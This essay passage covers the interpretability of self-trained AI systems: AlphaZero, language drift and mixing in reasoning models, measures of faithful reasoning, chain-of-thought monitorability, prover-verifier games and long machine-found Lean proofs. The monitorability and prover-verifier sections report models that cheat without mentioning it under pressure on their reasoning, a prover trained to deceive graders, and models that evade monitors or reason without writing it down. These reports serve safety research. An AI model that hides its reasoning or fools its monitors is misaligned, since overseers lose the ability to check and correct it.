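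One way to measure how much the named concepts explain would be to build a program from them alone and see how well it plays. Stockfish 8 is close to such a program. Its evaluation formula combines many of the concepts that McGrath's group found in AlphaZero, yet AlphaZero beat it while searching far fewer positions. So the familiar concepts, at least when combined in a formula, leave out much of what made AlphaZero's judgment better.

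Most of this work also ignores the search, even though it makes these systems much stronger. People understand the search procedure completely, but a single decision may depend on hundreds of the network's evaluations, and each needs its own explanation.

Researchers can best explain what AlphaZero learned early. Piece values and the importance of king safety emerged in roughly the first 128,000 of a million training steps, and Kramnik's comparisons of different versions also stopped there. AlphaZero's judgment became more refined over the remaining steps, but researchers can explain little of what it learned in that time apart from the few concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted.

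## Whether the reasoning and proofs of self-trained models stay readable

Language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which ought to make them much easier to understand than Go and chess networks. But the training that made them good at reasoning usually scores only the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the chain of thought is clear or accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

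### Why the writing can drift

Call the problem x, the written reasoning z and the right answer y. The model's chance of answering correctly is

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every chain of thought the model might write. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, point out that the reward depends only on this total. If a model replaced its English with a private code and the code led to the same answers, it would earn exactly as much. They prove that training on outcomes alone sets no limit on how far a model can move from human language. Supervised training does set one, because the model has to keep giving a high probability to the wording of its examples.

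The proof shows only that drift can happen. GRPO can also cause it by accident, since it gives every token in a solution the same advantage. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, four in plain English and four in a strange shorthand. One English solution and three shorthand solutions are correct. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the shorthand solutions average +0.5 and the English ones −0.5. Training then makes the shorthand more common, even if those solutions were correct more often only by luck.

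AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, so it had no human habits for training to erase. Sullivan and Koller cite 2018 experiments by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which simple agents that also started from scratch invented their own code of abstract symbols because communicating helped them earn rewards. A language model starts from human text, so nearly everything it samples when self-training begins is ordinary language. Self-training can only strengthen outputs that the model already samples.

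GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model also limits how far the model's language drifts. The limit was weaker for R1-Zero because DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, or about 25 times during training, so the penalty could slow the drift but didn't tie the model to its starting point.

### English and Chinese in one chain of thought

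R1-Zero, whose base model had learned from several languages, mainly English and Chinese, sometimes switched between those two within a single chain of thought. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models mix languages mostly while reasoning and still tend to answer in the language of the question. They also mix languages more on harder problems, for example more in college maths than in elementary maths. One would expect this if training scores only the answer and not the reasoning.

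*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked language mixing during GRPO training of a model with 1.5 billion weights. On English maths problems, the measured rate rose from 25% to 100%. Solutions that mixed languages scored higher on average than single-language solutions to the same problem, so training reinforced them, as with the shorthand above. That comparison alone doesn't show that switching languages helped the model reason, because the mixed solutions may have differed in other ways.

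DeepSeek corrected the language mixing in R1. It first trained the base model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it added a second reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target language is English and a right answer earns 1 point, a right solution entirely in English gets 2 points, a right one half in Chinese gets 1.5, and a wrong one entirely in English gets 1.

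According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the language reward made the model perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. The reward is a crude measure of readability because it ignores what the words mean, so fluent nonsense would receive the maximum score.

Mixing languages is also a fairly mild problem. Bilingual people often do it, and Sullivan and Koller doubt that it always counts as drift. Someone who reads both English and Chinese could probably follow much of what R1-Zero wrote.

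### Reasoning that nobody can follow

Other chains of thought make no sense in any language. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it found lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" in the model's internal reasoning. Sullivan and Koller reprint the passage and summarise a 2025 study by Jose. The study found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote seemingly meaningless text in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning, and that they performed considerably worse when that text was removed.

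The text was therefore useful, but it may not have carried a hidden meaning. Each token a model writes gives the network another round of computation before it answers, and that could help even if the token itself is meaningless.

Sullivan and Koller think that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If a base model can already solve a problem sometimes, training can favour those solutions, which are in ordinary language. Otherwise, training has to find new behaviour, which may bring new wording. In their experiments, when the base model couldn't already produce the required reasoning, models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under supervised training. If they are right, reasoning will be most readable where training adds least to what the model could already do.

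Separate runs also drifted in different directions, even with the same starting model and the same problems. A developer who hoped to use one copy of a model to read another's reasoning might find that the two no longer write the same way.

Their most pessimistic result is a proof that limiting drift always limits the reward a model can reach. It is weaker than it sounds, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time. However clearly it writes, a model that gets the question wrong once in a thousand tries has drifted by at least 0.37 on this measure. The minimum rises to 1.06 for a model that gets it wrong once in a million tries, and is infinite for one that never gets it wrong.

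Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that, on problems people usually get wrong, a model that wrote human-like reasoning and then gave the right answer would have to be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English. They leave open how much drift is needed in practice for good performance, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that at least one kind of readability can be kept with little loss of performance.

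### What a weaker reader can use

Jose used another language model to judge whether the text made sense. A strong judge may be able to follow reasoning that a weaker model or a person can't, so *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how much a model's reasoning helps a weak reader.

The researchers collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave the first part of each chain to two small models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion weights, and had them finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer parts to measure how much each chain helped the small models at each stage.

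The paper's overall rankings of 12 models only weakly support its summary, which says that the best models' reasoning helps weaker models least. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first for accuracy and 11th for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third and fourth for accuracy and first and third for helpfulness. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, but the overall rankings give only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

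Helpful reasoning was often long. Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 wrote thousands of tokens per problem, much of it repetitive, while one of the Gemma models averaged 686. A small model can use the extra text, but a person may stop reading halfway through.

Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because those companies provide only summaries of the models' reasoning. The public therefore can't tell how readable the original reasoning is.

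### Readable reasoning can still be unfaithful

Reasoning is readable if someone can follow it, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The strange passages in Jose's study were unreadable, yet the models seemed to depend on them. Reasoning can also be readable but unfaithful, as when a model writes a tidy argument for an answer it had already chosen.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured both properties. Their first measure, causal importance, cuts the chain of thought off at each token and makes the model answer immediately:

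CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after k of the T tokens, and JS measures the distance between two probabilities and is zero when they are equal. If the answer's probability is 90% before the model writes anything and still 90% at the end, the score is 0, however sensible the reasoning looks. If the probability jumps from 10% to 90% halfway through, the score is about 0.18.

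The second measure, sufficiency, uses a separate model, GPT-4o mini. The researchers remove the answer from the chain of thought and prompt GPT-4o mini to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The chain passes if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with important steps missing.

They then trained a model with 3 billion weights on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. In one task, the model had to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers. It got more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that did not show any of the intermediate grids.

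This is probably because the model didn't need to reason in writing. On tasks where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately had accuracy within roughly 5 percentage points of one trained to reason in writing. On the other tasks, the model trained with written reasoning was 18 points more accurate. Both scores rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. So a chain of thought is more trustworthy when the problem is too hard to solve without one.

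Yu and Tartaglini's group also found two fixes. They took eight of the worst tasks and first trained the model on a few explanations written by a stronger model, o3-mini, before starting reinforcement learning:

| Example explanations | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

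Accuracy rose too, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The other fix, which needs no examples, adds one of the two measures to the reward. Reasoning improved on both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained after the researchers removed such copies.

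The fixes were tested on small models and short puzzles, so they may not work as well on problems at the limit of what large models can do. Still, they are a counterexample to the idea that clearer reasoning must be less accurate.

### How much the writing still reveals

Developers read chains of thought partly to catch models that are planning to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a promising but imperfect safeguard and warned that it might be fragile. By late 2026, one of the main threats to it was that models were getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, a problem largely separate from garbled text.

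The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, uses maths problems to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes.

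*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent test on a wider range of tasks, gives a similar figure, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Before Astra, the same researchers had expected models to reach about 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, investigates the causes by measuring what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better pretraining and some changes in network design improve what models can do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over the chain of thought, so the methods that let models learn from their own output may also make that output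 a less reliable guide to what they are doing. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more capable.

The link with pretraining makes sense, because a network that predicts text better has learned to do more before it writes the next token. A network's design can also let it do more before each token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more steps of work without writing them out.

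Models have also become better at controlling their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented poor control as reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it. ifeng reports that in later tests by AISI, recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Those tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

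AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

### Training a model to be easy to check

The obvious remedy, rewarding the model when its reasoning passes a monitor's grading, can backfire. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety document about a small training run in which direct pressure on the reasoning made a model cheat more often without mentioning it.

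In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make the grader harder to fool by training two models against each other on grade-school maths. The smaller model, the verifier, grades solutions and learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. The larger model, the prover, writes the solutions in one of two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for right answers that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns reward for wrong answers that convince it.

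The sneaky role makes the verifier harder to fool. Without it, the prover could learn whatever style the verifier scores highly, including a confident tone or neat formatting. When the sneaky prover finds a trick that makes a wrong solution look right, that solution enters the verifier's training data, and the verifier learns to discount the trick. Ideally, the helpful prover can then convince the verifier only with solutions that are easy to check. AlphaStar's exploiters similarly produced training data from the weaknesses they found.

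The verifier became more robust during training. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the small verifier was the only judge used in training. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, so a developer has to be sure which role a model is playing.

The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but got only about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner's group called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

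Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the tax by splitting the job in two. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and it loses reward if it changes the answer. On another set of grade-school problems, the results were:

| Model | Right answers |
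|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The loss in the last row looks enormous, but the prover in that comparison had to write its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused much of the loss. They also didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

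A translation can't show how the solver reached its answer, because the translator only has to reach the same result. That is enough for a student who wants to check a sum, but it doesn't help someone trying to find out whether a model is planning something.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. No monitor takes part in this stage, so the model is rewarded less for learning what a monitor overlooks. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after other training, which in one case compressed the reasoning and in another taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitoring worked better afterwards in all three.

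### Proofs that are certain but hard to read

People can trust a proof in Lean without reading it, as long as they check that the theorem's statement and definitions mean what they should. But a system such as AlphaProof is rewarded for any complete proof, however tangled. Of the four things that can make a Go move hard to understand, Lean removes only one for proofs, which is being unable to tell whether the result is good. People may still be unable to learn anything from the proof.

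The Riemann hypothesis shows how much longer a formal proof can be than the statement it proves. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It holds that every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions. This can be stated in a few lines of Lean, but the proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026 is 17 million lines long.

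Reading the proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. Five days later there was a version with 76,000 lines, which would take 26 days at the same pace. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed both versions.

A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, because a single line of Lean can call an automatic procedure that fills in hundreds of steps. But people can at least start looking for the main ideas in 76,000 lines, which is hardly practical in 17 million.

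Alpöge was closer to the proof than anyone else. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The remark is about finding the proof, and a person can come to understand an argument that someone else finished, but it suggests that supervising the work was not enough to keep up with it.

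Mathematicians can use a result without understanding its proof. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof of it would remove that assumption even if nobody could follow the proof. But mathematicians would need to understand the proof to adapt its method to another problem, or to learn why the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line.

The invariant subspace problem turned out very differently. It is about operators, which turn each vector in a space into another vector. In a space with finitely many dimensions (at least two) and complex coordinates, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. In infinitely many dimensions, there may be no such line. For example, the operator that shifts an infinite list of numbers one place to the right and puts a zero in front has no such line. It does have a larger invariant subspace,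 meaning a subspace that it maps into itself. The lists that begin with zero form one, because shifting any of them gives another list that begins with zero.

Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must have a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A paper signed by Claude, which Anthropic posted on 2 December 2026, gives an operator that has no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

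The paper is five pages long and a specialist can work through it line by line, so a machine-written proof can still be readable. Part of the difference is that a counterexample needs only one operator and an argument that it works, while the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros. Even a reader who follows all five pages still has much to explain, such as what separates this operator from the many, like the shift, that do have invariant subspaces.
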